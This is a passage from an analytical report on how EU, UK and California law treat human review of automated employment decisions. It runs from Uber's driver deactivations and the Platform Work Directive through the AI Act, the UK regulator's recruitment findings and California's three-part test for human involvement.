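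Such a figure would not have decided the four drivers' cases, because a team that clears 150 people can still approve the next deactivation without opening the file. For an individual driver, the useful evidence would be a note, made at the time, of what the two reviewers looked at and why they rejected an innocent explanation.

Uber described the signals as signs of potential fraud that needed investigation, and investigators who start from a suspicion usually find that some suspects are innocent. If the team had cleared nobody, that would therefore look worse for Uber than for an employer whose software flags only obvious cases. Uber could answer that ERAF was very accurate, but it would need evidence other than the team's own approvals.

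Because both reviewers had to agree before a driver was dismissed, Uber could also have reported how often they disagreed. If each reviewer would have cleared 100 of the 1,000 drivers, between 100 and 200 would be cleared in total, depending on how many drivers both reviewers chose. Regular disagreement would suggest that the second reviewer wasn't just copying the first. If they always agreed, the second might have been copying, or the protocols might have left little room for judgment.

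Trade secrets are a poor reason for withholding totals like these, since a fraudster learns nothing about ERAF's rules from the number of drivers cleared. Uber may have stayed silent because the figures were bad, because nobody had counted, or because its lawyers saw no need for them after winning in 2021.

Given the AP's decision, the same count is also evidence about the initial blocks. If the software blocks all 1,000 drivers immediately and the team later clears 150, the clearances are good evidence of real review before the permanent deactivations. They also show that 150 drivers lost income, perhaps only briefly, before anyone had checked whether the software was right.

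## European Union rules on the authority of reviewers

The requirement that reviewers have authority comes from regulators' guidance on the GDPR, since Article 22 does not mention it. Judges have had to work out for themselves what a company's reviewers could actually do. Two EU laws from 2024 put reviewers' authority into legislation. The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. The AI Act covers, among other things, software that employers use to hire, monitor, promote and dismiss staff.

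### The right to override under the Platform Work Directive

Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to oversee the decisions that their automated systems take or support. The people who do this must have the necessary competence, training and authority, "including for overriding automated decisions" (official text, EUR-Lex). The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing this job. Because the article lists authority separately, "competence" presumably means skill, which avoids the ambiguity in the Spanish ministry's guide.

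Platforms must also provide "sufficient human resources". The directive sets no staffing ratio, but an inspector could compare caseloads with working hours, as with the retailer's recruiter. One full-time employee reviewing 1,200 flagged drivers a month would have about seven and a half minutes for each.

Article 10(5) requires "a human being" to take the most serious decisions, not just oversee them. These are restrictions, suspensions, terminations and any other decision that does equivalent harm. The preamble defines restriction as any limit on someone's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. An automatic temporary block like the ones Uber used would therefore breach the article, however carefully someone reviewed it the next day. The article has no exception for emergencies, so the platform needs somebody on duty who can suspend a driver if a passenger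 reports an assault at three in the morning.

The person who takes such a decision may not have the same guarantees as an overseer. Article 10(2) gives competence, training, authority and protection to the people in charge of "oversight and evaluation", while Article 10(5) requires only that a human being take the decision. A platform might argue that an employee who closes accounts is not an overseer and needs none of these guarantees. This argument seems weak on authority, because someone who cannot refuse to close an account has not really decided to close it. It is stronger on protection, but national legislators could remove the doubt by protecting anyone who decides on an account.

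Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system took or supported. They do not have to show that human involvement was insignificant, a requirement that was an obstacle for the Uber driver whom the company had interviewed. The platform must name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the reasons. If it restricts, suspends or terminates a worker's account, or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

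The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a reasoned written answer. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or pay compensation where it cannot. The deadline for corrections is two weeks from "the adoption of the decision", so if a worker asks for a review on day ten, the correction is due on day 14, but the answer is not due until day 24. National laws will presumably fix this mismatch. A more serious weakness is that Article 11, titled "Human review", does not specify in its paragraph on reviews who must carry them out or what powers that person needs. The article also excludes people who count as business users under a 2019 regulation on online platforms, which has its own complaint procedure.

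Evidence from outside Europe suggests why it matters that a person reviews a case before the account is closed. Simet and Bacciarelli report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026) that nearly a third of platform workers in a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of that group were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may be more willing to answer such a survey. Even if the true share is much lower, many workers lose income over accusations that a reviewer would have rejected.

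### Why reviewers need protection from reprisals

A reviewer may be afraid to override an automated system despite having a working "override" button and written permission to use it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, counts this fear as a limit on authority. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) rejects the common assumption that the people operating an automated system will always have meaningful authority to override it, since they may fear the consequences, particularly if the system later turns out to have been right.

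Those consequences are often lopsided. If a reviewer clears a flagged driver who then defrauds passengers, the file shows who cleared the driver. If the reviewer approves the dismissal of an innocent driver, the company may never find out, and the reviewer can point to the software. Let *p* be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the software is wrong about a driver, *A* the personal cost to the reviewer of approving a wrong recommendation, and *O* the personal cost of overriding a correct one. A reviewer who cares only about these costs will override when

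*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, which is the same as *p* > *O* / (*A* + *O*).

If wrongly overriding the software and wrongly approving its decision are equally bad for the reviewer, the reviewer does best to override whenever the software is more likely to be wrong than right. If a mistaken override is nine times as bad for the reviewer, they have to be more than 90% sure the software is wrong. Someone who thinks a driver is 80% likely to be innocent will then approve the dismissal. Real reviewers usually care about the driver too, so this calculation exaggerates the effect. But it shows how an employer can lower the override rate without taking away reviewers' formal powers or changing their opinion of any case.

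Protection from dismissal and discipline lowers *O*. The directive's phrase "other adverse treatment" is probably broad enough to cover a withheld bonus or a run of bad shifts. The difficult disputes will be about performance, because a platform must be able to retrain or move a reviewer whose overrides are usually mistaken, and Article 10 does not specify who has to prove the reason for doing so. Evidence that the platform also checks approvals for mistakes would be useful. If it audits only overrides, reviewers will soon learn that approving is safer than overriding.

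### Four countries met the deadline

Member states had to transpose the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count that Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* and Haász (2026) repeated in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Simet and Bacciarelli, writing the day before the deadline, had counted three countries, all of these except Lithuania.

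Haász mentions that three other countries, Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia, have already met parts of the directive, and that Malta and Cyprus have laws giving platform workers employment status. Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that on 25 September the chamber representing Germany's federal states asked the government for a bill.

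On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to transpose the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that don't. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for transposing a directive on whistleblower protection late.

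The delay matters for workers because a directive binds states, and an individual generally cannot rely on it directly against a private company. If an algorithm closes a Berlin courier's account tomorrow, the courier can still rely on the GDPR, where the meaning of "solely" automated is disputed, but cannot yet demand that the platform comply with Article 10. Reviewers in most of the EU also still lack the directive's protection from reprisals.

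### High-risk employment systems under the AI Act

The AI Act applies to the retailer with 900 applicants, but the directive does not, because the retailer is not a platform. The Act's list of high-risk systems includes software for filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotions and dismissals, and monitoring performance, with some exceptions for tools that play only a minor part.

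The Act divides oversight duties between the supplier of the system and the employer that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Under Article 26, the employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

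Either the supplier or the employer can leave the reviewer powerless. Suppose the retailer's software has a button that moves a rejected applicant to the interview list, but company policy reserves it for a regional manager who never opens the program. The supplier has probably done its part and the employer has not. If the recruiter has full authority but the software sends every rejection before anyone can open the file, the supplier may be at fault.

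Article 26 of the AI Act contains no express protection from reprisals, and it leaves employers free to organise their own staff and resources for oversight. A recruiter whose manager punishes overrides could reasonably argue that the company never gave its overseers real authority, but that argument gives the recruiter no clear claim after losing the job. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of it, but a recruiter who only moves an applicant from the reject list to the interview list has not reported a breach.

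The AI Act also does not require a human to make hiring or dismissal decisions. Oversight can mean watching a system and stepping in when something goes wrong. The retailer might satisfy the Act with a trained recruiter who monitors the software as it sends out rejections and can stop it at any time. Those 740 rejections would still be solely automated under the GDPR, so the retailer would still need a GDPR exception.

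### Dates, draft guidelines and a draft standard

The duties for high-risk employment systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* (2026). Despite the similar name, it is separate from the proposal to change Article 22 of the GDPR. Until December 2027, the AI Act does not oblige an employer to give anyone authority over its hiring software.

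On 19 May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, and it took comments until 23 June, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Under the draft, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's classification, because human involvement cannot change the system's intended purpose, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. For example, software that ranks job applications is still high-risk if an HR manager signs off on the final hire, as Hayes Solicitors explain in *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. The classification depends on whether the tool materially influences the decision, as Angene (2026) writes in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*.

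The GDPR's incentive to add a human click is missing here because the software is high-risk with or without the click, and the retailer must still staff the oversight properly. An outsider can also apply the "material influence" test more easily than "meaningful involvement". It focuses on how the score affected the outcome, much as the Court of Justice looked at what banks did with SCHUFA's scores.

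A technical standard may give more detail on oversight. The German standards institute published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as containing terminology, requirements and guidance on human oversight for every sector, aimed mainly at organisations that sell AI systems or put them into service. Given that scope, it will probably help suppliers more than employers, and it is unlikely to settle how many applications a recruiter can properly review in a day.

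### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks people cannot do what rules of this kind require. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world that call for a person to oversee individual decisions. Twenty of them restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green ranks this as the least demanding of three approaches. Other policies are stricter, such as a Washington State law that lets public agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

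Green finds two flaws in all three approaches. First, according to the great majority of the research Green reviewed, people cannot reliably perform the oversight that the policies require. Second, the policies do harm because legislators assume that people can. A government agency adopts a poor algorithm that it might otherwise have rejected, because it expects a person to catch the mistakes. When the person misses them, the agency and the vendor can blame a junior employee.

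The retailer might buy software that scores job applicants without any evidence that high scorers make better supervisors, then give a recruiter full authority, training and a month to review the results. If the scores are worthless, the best outcome is that the recruiter ignores them and the retailer has wasted its money. If the recruiter trusts them, worthless scores determine who gets an interview, while the company's records show a properly reviewed process.

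Protection from reprisals helps reviewers who would otherwise keep quiet about disagreeing with the software, but not those whom automation bias keeps from disagreeing. The AI Act requires a design that keeps people aware of this bias, but awareness may not be enough. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. Reading mammograms differs from reading CVs, but researchers have also found that people defer to faulty recommendations in hiring.

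Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard, but does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone or that governments should never use them. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, the agency could not use it, with or without a reviewer. If the agency plans to rely on reviewers, it would have to produce evidence that this oversight works and that the algorithm improves the reviewers' decisions. The agency would then make the justification public and wait for approval before using the system.

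Green wrote about governments, and a private employer has no electorate to approve its hiring software. The closest equivalent is probably the workforce, which the Platform Work Directive already gives a limited role. Platforms must give workers' representatives their data protection impact assessment and consult them before introducing or substantially changing automated systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay the reasonable cost of an expert to help the representatives. But the representatives can give only an opinion and cannot stop the platform from using a system, and applicants have no part in the process.

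The second flaw Green identifies also applies unevenly to EU law. It fits Article 22 of the GDPR well, because a human reviewer releases the employer from a restriction there, but it fits the AI Act less well. High-risk systems must meet the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and risk management whoever reviews their output, so a supplier cannot excuse a bad model by pointing to the customer's recruiter. However, the supplier of an employment system normally checks its own compliance, without needing outside approval.

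### Whether better conditions can make oversight work

The main reply to Green is that many reviewers fail because their employers put them in conditions where they cannot review well. If a recruiter has fifteen seconds per application, sees only a score and fears trouble for disagreeing, poor results are weak evidence of what recruiters could do in better conditions. The EDPS takes a similar position. It accepts that adding a person is unlikely by itself to prevent harmful decisions, and it rejects the assumption that people and machines together automatically do better than either alone. But it treats these as reasons to structure oversight carefully.

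The EDPS suggests that the software should show a confidence level and a clear rationale for each result. It should also pass cases that don't fit its criteria to a person, as when someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. The interface should encourage critical thinking. In recruitment, for example, the "reject" button could stay inactive until the recruiter has opened the application. The employer is responsible for other conditions, such as time, training and a clear division of tasks. The EDPS also wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that the process is automated and to organise their oversight accordingly.

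These measures are plausible, but the mammogram experiment did not test whether confidence figures or training would restore the lost accuracy. The EDPS also cites police in Durham, in the north of England, as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed the output of HART, a tool that predicted whether suspects would reoffend. Frequent agreement alone does not establish automation bias, and the EDPS gives no figures on how often the officers followed the tool when it was wrong.

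The EDPS also uses the example of Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, to show that oversight fails without authority. In 2020 Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help and faced demands for non-disclosure agreements. The example is awkward for both sides because the advisory group was an institutional body, of roughly the kind that Green would rely on. Moving the review of hiring decisions from a recruiter to a committee does not help if the committee can only advise.

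Green would accept human reviewers where evidence shows that they work, so the disagreement with defenders of better-designed oversight is about who should produce that evidence and when. Neither Article 10 of the directive nor Article 26 of the AI Act requires an employer to show, before using a system, that its reviewers notice wrong recommendations. The directive does require platforms to evaluate the impact of individual decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved, but a system may have been suspending people's accounts for two years before the first evaluation. The representatives could use the evaluation to ask for override figures and the outcomes of cases that workers contested.

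## The UK regulator's review of automated recruitment

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since replaced Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an employer may usually let software reject applicants without human involvement if it gives them certain safeguards. The employer owes applicants those safeguards only if no recruiter genuinely reviewed the decision. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, reported that many employers were probably misjudging whether their recruiters' reviews were genuine.

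### Safeguards instead of a general ban

The Act replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Before the reform, the word "meaningful" appeared only in guidance. The ICO calls the new wording a clarification in *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of its recruitment report, because it had never accepted a token gesture or a rubber stamp as human involvement.

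Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The same rule appears in *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the parallel provision for law enforcement, which has applied in full since 5 February 2026. The law enforcement provision covers only decisions that harm the person, while Article 22A covers any decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22A may therefore also cover interview invitations that the retailer's software sends to its top scorers without human review.

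The safeguards in Article 22C require the employer to tell people about the decision and to let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The ICO describes the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. An employer in the EU must fit its automated rejections into one of three exceptions. A British employer needs only an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and the ICO thinks "legitimate interests" will usually be the right one, as the law firm Pannone Corporate explains in *Making automated decisions during recruitment*.

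The old restriction still applies to sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An employer that bases a solely automated decision even partly on such data needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that requires the decision. Employers could fall under this restriction without realising it. When the ICO audited suppliers of hiring software, it found that some tools inferred applicants' ethnicity from their names.

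### What the ICO examined

The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence from over 30 employers that spoke voluntarily to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. Pannone Corporate puts the number at 37. The ICO stresses that the review was not an audit or an investigation.

They mostly used the software early in the process, for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate or first jobs where CVs reveal little. The tools scored CVs, written answers and interview transcripts, or rated people on games and psychometric tests. Some evaluated the language and tone of video interviews to predict personality types. The ICO's *Key findings* describe a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 places and gives a personality assessment to everyone who meets the basic requirements.

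Most of the employers believed their software only supported decisions. They told the ICO that hiring managers had to look at the scores, usually on a dashboard, and manually select who went to the next stage. But they could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. It concluded that many of these employers were likely making solely automated decisions.

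Employers that did not think they were making automated decisions had not set up the safeguards for them, which left applicants without that protection. Their privacy notices often contained only general information about the tool or a reference to the supplier's policy. Many did have an ordinary procedure for contesting a rejection, which the ICO considers a good starting point.

The evidence supports "likely" but not much more. The ICO does not report how many of the employers had the problem. It examined how they organised hiring, not what happened to individual applicants, so it has no count of how often managers advanced applicants with low scores. The employers also volunteered, which could skew the sample in either direction. Those with something to hide probably stayed away, which would make the problem more common than the review suggests, but those unsure of their own process may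 have been keener to talk. The ICO's *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026) reports that the regulator wrote to 16 organisations it thought were probably making automated decisions about candidates, and that all 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

The finding also casts doubt on surveys that ask employers to classify themselves. The impact assessment for the ICO's new guidance, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 1% of UK businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10% of large ones, reported making automated decisions in 2024. The ICO infers that true automation is rare because many systems keep some human involvement. Its own recruitment report suggests instead that employers wrongly count a manager with a dashboard as human involvement. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 HR and recruitment staff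 by the background-checking company Zinc, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

### The red, amber and green candidates

In one ICO case study, a manager sees each candidate's overall score as red, amber or green, along with a copy of the candidate's answers. The manager was trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on green candidates, may look at some amber ones, and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO says the red rejections are solely automated because the manager rubber-stamps them.

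This manager apparently has everything an employer could put in a policy document. Nothing in the case suggests that the manager lacks the power to move a red candidate forward, and the answers are one click away. Only actual consideration is missing. The training may have contributed, because someone told to review the scores can look at a red label and feel that the job is done without reading the answers, which could show the label to be wrong.

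The ICO contrasts this with a recruiter whose software analyses interview answers and ranks the candidates. The recruiter reviews every score and profile, including the answers, weighs the software's recommendations against other material such as CVs, and then decides whether each candidate goes forward. This is meaningful involvement, so the rules on automated decisions do not apply.

The ICO does not require a person to disagree with the system for their involvement to count. This recruiter could follow the ranking from top to bottom and still have made every decision, while the manager with the red candidates could advance one of them and still have rubber-stamped the others. The two examples differ in how much each person read and thought about before deciding. A log of which answers the manager opened, and for how long, would be some evidence of that.

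If a job requires a particular certificate, the employer can ask about it in a screening question at the start and automatically turn away anyone who answers no. The ICO does not count this as an automated decision. The remaining candidates have met the basic requirements, so a red label on one of them reflects a judgment about personality or skill, which is hard to check at a glance. This partly answers the possible objection that some red candidates are so plainly unsuitable that a manager needs only a glance to reject them.

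### Each candidate and each stage

The ICO judges human involvement separately for each candidate. Within one recruitment round, a successful applicant may get a proper review while an unsuccessful one gets a click, and the review of the first does nothing for the second. It also expects a person to make the decision at every stage. The ICO's *Understanding how meaningful human involvement applies* follows a recruitment process through several steps:

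| Step | What a person does | Is it a solely automated decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A yes/no question about an essential requirement | Sets the question and the required answer in advance | No |
| Rejection below a minimum fit score | Nothing at the time of the rejection | Yes |
| Rejection of people who passed the minimum but ranked too low | Rejects them by hand without considering every application | Yes |
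| Appointment or rejection after a face-to-face interview | Meets the candidate and decides | No |

The second row matches the ten-candidates example in the Spanish guide. The third goes slightly further than that example, because a manager personally rejects people who had all passed the software's test. Suppose the retailer's managers invite the 30 highest scorers out of the 160 above the cut-off and reject the other 130 without reading their applications. Adding the 740 below the cut-off gives 870 solely automated rejections among 900 applicants, even though managers interviewed all 30 of the remaining candidates.

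Hiring managers choose which traits matter, and psychologists help design the tests. The ICO says this is not enough human intervention, because these people do their work long before any real decision and cannot change the result for a particular person.

This is harder to reconcile with the first row of the table, where a person also sets a rule in advance and a machine applies it, yet the ICO treats the result as the person's decision. The ICO distinguishes between applying a fixed rule, such as checking for a certificate, and evaluating a person, such as by producing a fit score. The distinction is clear for a right-to-work check but less clear beyond that. An employer could replace its fit score with fifteen yes/no questions about experience and reject anyone who misses one. The ICO would probably object, since its examples concern essential job requirements, but it has not set a limit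 on the number of such questions.

### The choice and what it costs

The ICO allows employers either to involve a person meaningfully in every decision about every candidate, or to let the software decide and give candidates the safeguards for automated decisions. An employer whose staff read only the promising applications cannot treat every decision at that stage as having meaningful human involvement.

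If all 10,000 of the company's applicants met the basic requirements and a recruiter spent five minutes on each application, the reading would take about 833 hours, or 104 working days. If the software rejected 9,900 people and 2% of them asked for a review, spending half an hour on each of those 198 cases would take 99 hours. On these assumptions, reviews on request would take as long as reading every application only if about one in six rejected applicants asked for one.

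The safeguards place other burdens on employers. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a chapter of its draft guidance, says that an employer must explain the actual decision to each person, and that repeating the general description in a privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should include the factors that contributed to the decision. All 9,900 people would need an explanation, and software that produces a score without recording what went into it could not provide one. According to Pannone Corporate, the employer must also carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts. The maximum fine for breaking UK data protection law is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

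Employers must answer a request within a month, or within three months if it is complex, which is slow for recruitment. If the retailer fills its supervisor jobs in three weeks and a reviewer reverses a rejection in the fourth, no job is left for the applicant. The ICO requires that a review be able to change the decision, so an employer would be wise to finish its reviews before it makes offers.

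Employers therefore still have an incentive to fake human review after the reform, but a different one. A British employer no longer needs a recruiter to approve the software's decisions to avoid a ban, but having one click "approve" still appears to spare it from explaining thousands of decisions individually. An honest employer with many applicants will probably automate the decisions and provide the safeguards. Most of its rejected applicants will then never have a person look at their application, although they should at least learn why the software rejected them.

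### What the draft guidance requires of reviewers

On the same day as the recruitment report, the ICO published draft guidance for all organisations that make automated decisions. In the chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), it lists what a person should do or have for their involvement to be meaningful:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
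- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

The person should meet these criteria for every decision. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. A recruiter who independently assesses a random tenth of the rejections may learn a good deal about the software, but the other nine tenths remain solely automated. The requirement to cover every decision settles, at least for the ICO, a question that Todolí Signes's proposal left open.

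The ICO is stricter about timing than about the other criteria. The review *must* come before the employer applies the decision and while the recommendation can still change. The other criteria use "should", as does the advice to keep a record of how the person was involved. Luís Rijo explains in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) that the ICO uses such words deliberately to separate legal requirements from good practice. An employer could therefore argue that keeping no record breaks no rule, but it would still have trouble proving that a review took place, as Uber found in Amsterdam.

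Two workplace examples in the draft illustrate the profiling factor. In one, a clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. In the other, a system predicts a factory worker's productivity and sets the pay for each shift. This decision is solely automated because nobody reviews the result. Even with a reviewer, it would be harder to check than the lateness warning, because an HR manager can compare clocking-in data with the rota but has no similar record for checking a productivity prediction. The ICO warns that complex profiling makes it difficult for reviewers to explain or challenge an outcome.

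For recruitment, the ICO adds that reviewers should not give the tool's recommendations "disproportionate weight". It does not define the phrase, so its meaning is about as uncertain for employers as that of the Court of Justice's "draws strongly" in the SCHUFA case.

The five criteria do not specify how often a reviewer should disagree with the system, and they include no instruction to monitor agreement. In 2019, however, the ICO wrote that regular monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). It warned that these reviewers' decisions might count as solely automated. It also wanted reviewers to be confident that nobody would penalise them for overriding the system, a condition missing from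 the 2026 list.

The 2019 approach seems better than the new silence on how often reviewers agree with the software. It treated frequent agreement as a reason to look more closely, but allowed reviewers to justify it. A recruiter who agreed with 99% of the software's rejections could produce notes showing that they had considered the applications. Without any monitoring, an employer may not find out until a regulator asks that a manager only glances at candidates rated red.

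The draft does mention overrides in connection with reviews on request. The ICO tells organisations to monitor the outcomes, because reviewers who regularly change contested decisions may have uncovered a fault in the system. This is sensible, but the reversal rate covers only people who asked for a review. If 10 of the retailer's 740 rejected applicants ask and 4 succeed, the rate is 40%. The other 730 rejections may include many similar mistakes or hardly any, since people with a strong case are probably more likely to ask.

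### Objections and unfinished rules

The consultation on the draft closed on 29 May 2026. The ICO had not published the final version by 13 November, when its report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), described the guidance on automated decisions as still forthcoming. The previous guidance remains available in the meantime, as the ICO explains in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

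Regulations that took effect on 12 May 2026 also required the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making* (2026). Rijo reports that in October the regulator was still collecting evidence on AI agents for the code. In early November, the newsletter Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) ran an article on what to expect from it. The same issue reported that a new Information Commission had replaced the ICO, so the Commission will have to finish the code.

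Employers' main complaint is that they cannot tell what the law requires. In its impact assessment, the ICO cites its own 2025 research, in which around half of the organisations that make automated decisions named a lack of regulatory clarity as a challenge. Participants at an ICO meeting on recruitment said it was hard to ensure and demonstrate that human involvement was more than token. The law firm Slaughter and May raises a different concern in *New ICO guidance on ADM*, that the ICO's new examples of significant effects, such as dynamic pricing, may bring more kinds of decision under the rules.

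The ICO's cost estimate will not reassure many employers, because it covers only the cost of reading the guidance. The ICO puts this at £111 per organisation, or about £4.9 million for the 44,000 businesses it thinks make automated decisions. It also expects them to spend money on changing their processes, testing for fairness and handling requests, but it gives no figures for this spending and attributes most of it to the Act. That attribution is defensible as accounting, but employers have to pay for the recruiters whether the Act or the guidance is the cause. The figure of 44,000 is probably also too low, because it comes from the survey in which businesses classified themselves.

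In its impact assessment, the ICO considered giving employers more precise instructions that would describe the stages of automation in detail, with varying degrees of human involvement, and specify which count as meaningful. It rated this option as highly as the one it chose on everything except deliverability, because it feared long delays and too heavy a burden on itself and smaller organisations. It chose the shorter guidance as an interim solution and left further refinement to the code.

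## California's three-part test and other United States rules

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 22 of the GDPR, so states and cities have written their own rules on automated employment decisions. California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, define human involvement by three conditions. Employers have until 1 January 2027 to meet the regulations' duties on automated decisions. The rules in New York City and Colorado depend instead on how much the software's output influenced the decision.

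### The three conditions

California's rules apply to technology that uses personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", in the wording quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains, human involvement requires a reviewer to:

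- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

All three conditions must hold. Suppose the retailer with 900 applicants is in California, and its recruiter sees an applicant with a score of 58, two points below the cut-off. To meet the first condition, the recruiter must know what the score measures (perhaps how closely a CV resembles those of past supervisors) and whether a two-point gap is meaningful. If the vendor has told the retailer only that higher scores are better, the recruiter fails this condition even after reading the whole CV.

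The second condition requires the recruiter to open the application and weigh it against the score. The third isn't met if only a regional manager can move someone to the interview list. A recruiter might meet all three conditions for some applicants but not others. The definition refers to "a decision", which suggests judging each rejection separately, as the UK regulator does.

California's conditions do not mention time or protection from reprisals. An employer could argue that a recruiter who has fifteen seconds per application has still "reviewed" it, but would find it harder to claim that the recruiter analysed it.

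The regulations cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. These businesses must notify people before using the technology and, on request, explain how it produced its output and how they used that output. They must also offer a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, employers are exempt from this last duty in hiring if they use the tool solely to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The retailer's rejected applicants may therefore have no right under these rules to have anyone look at their case.

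### How the definition narrowed

In 2023 the California Privacy Protection Agency, which wrote the regulations, proposed covering any system that facilitates human decisions "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. The agency later limited this to tools that replace human decision-making or "substantially facilitate" it, meaning that the output is a key factor in the person's decision. The agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024), published that November, kept this version. It would have covered a CV-scoring tool even if the recruiter read every CV, as long as the recruiter relied mainly on the score.

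Businesses objected that this was no longer regulation of automated decisions. One comment in the file published by the California Privacy Protection Agency argued that the state's privacy act does not authorise rules for human decisions just because technology informs them, and gave the example of a business that consults a review website's ranking before choosing a plumber. The example is relevant because the regulations also cover independent contracting opportunities. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected among other things that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions.

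In May 2025 the California Privacy Protection Agency replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace" and added the three conditions. Its board adopted the regulations on 24 July. The *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* cites simplicity for businesses and consistency with other jurisdictions as reasons for the changes. The agency also wrote that it was focusing for now on use without any human involvement, which it considered higher-risk, and might revisit the definition.

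That reasoning assumes that a reviewer lowers the risk, which Green disputes. The agency also removed some of the other checks on reviewers, which weakens the reasoning further. Businesses no longer have to evaluate the need for human involvement in their risk assessments or notify people automatically after an adverse decision, so an applicant who wants to know what role the software played has to ask.

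Labour and privacy groups had wanted broader coverage. The argument for it is that employers seldom leave a decision entirely to software, so a rule limited to decisions without human involvement misses much of the software's influence. A recruiter who meets all three conditions may still give the score 80% of the weight, and a wrong score then harms an applicant nearly as much as if no one had reviewed the decision. One commenter worried that companies would call their tools "AI" and claim an exemption because the California Privacy Protection Agency had deleted that term. The agency replied that the definition covers such tools anyway, which seems right.

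### Leaving the rules by adding a reviewer

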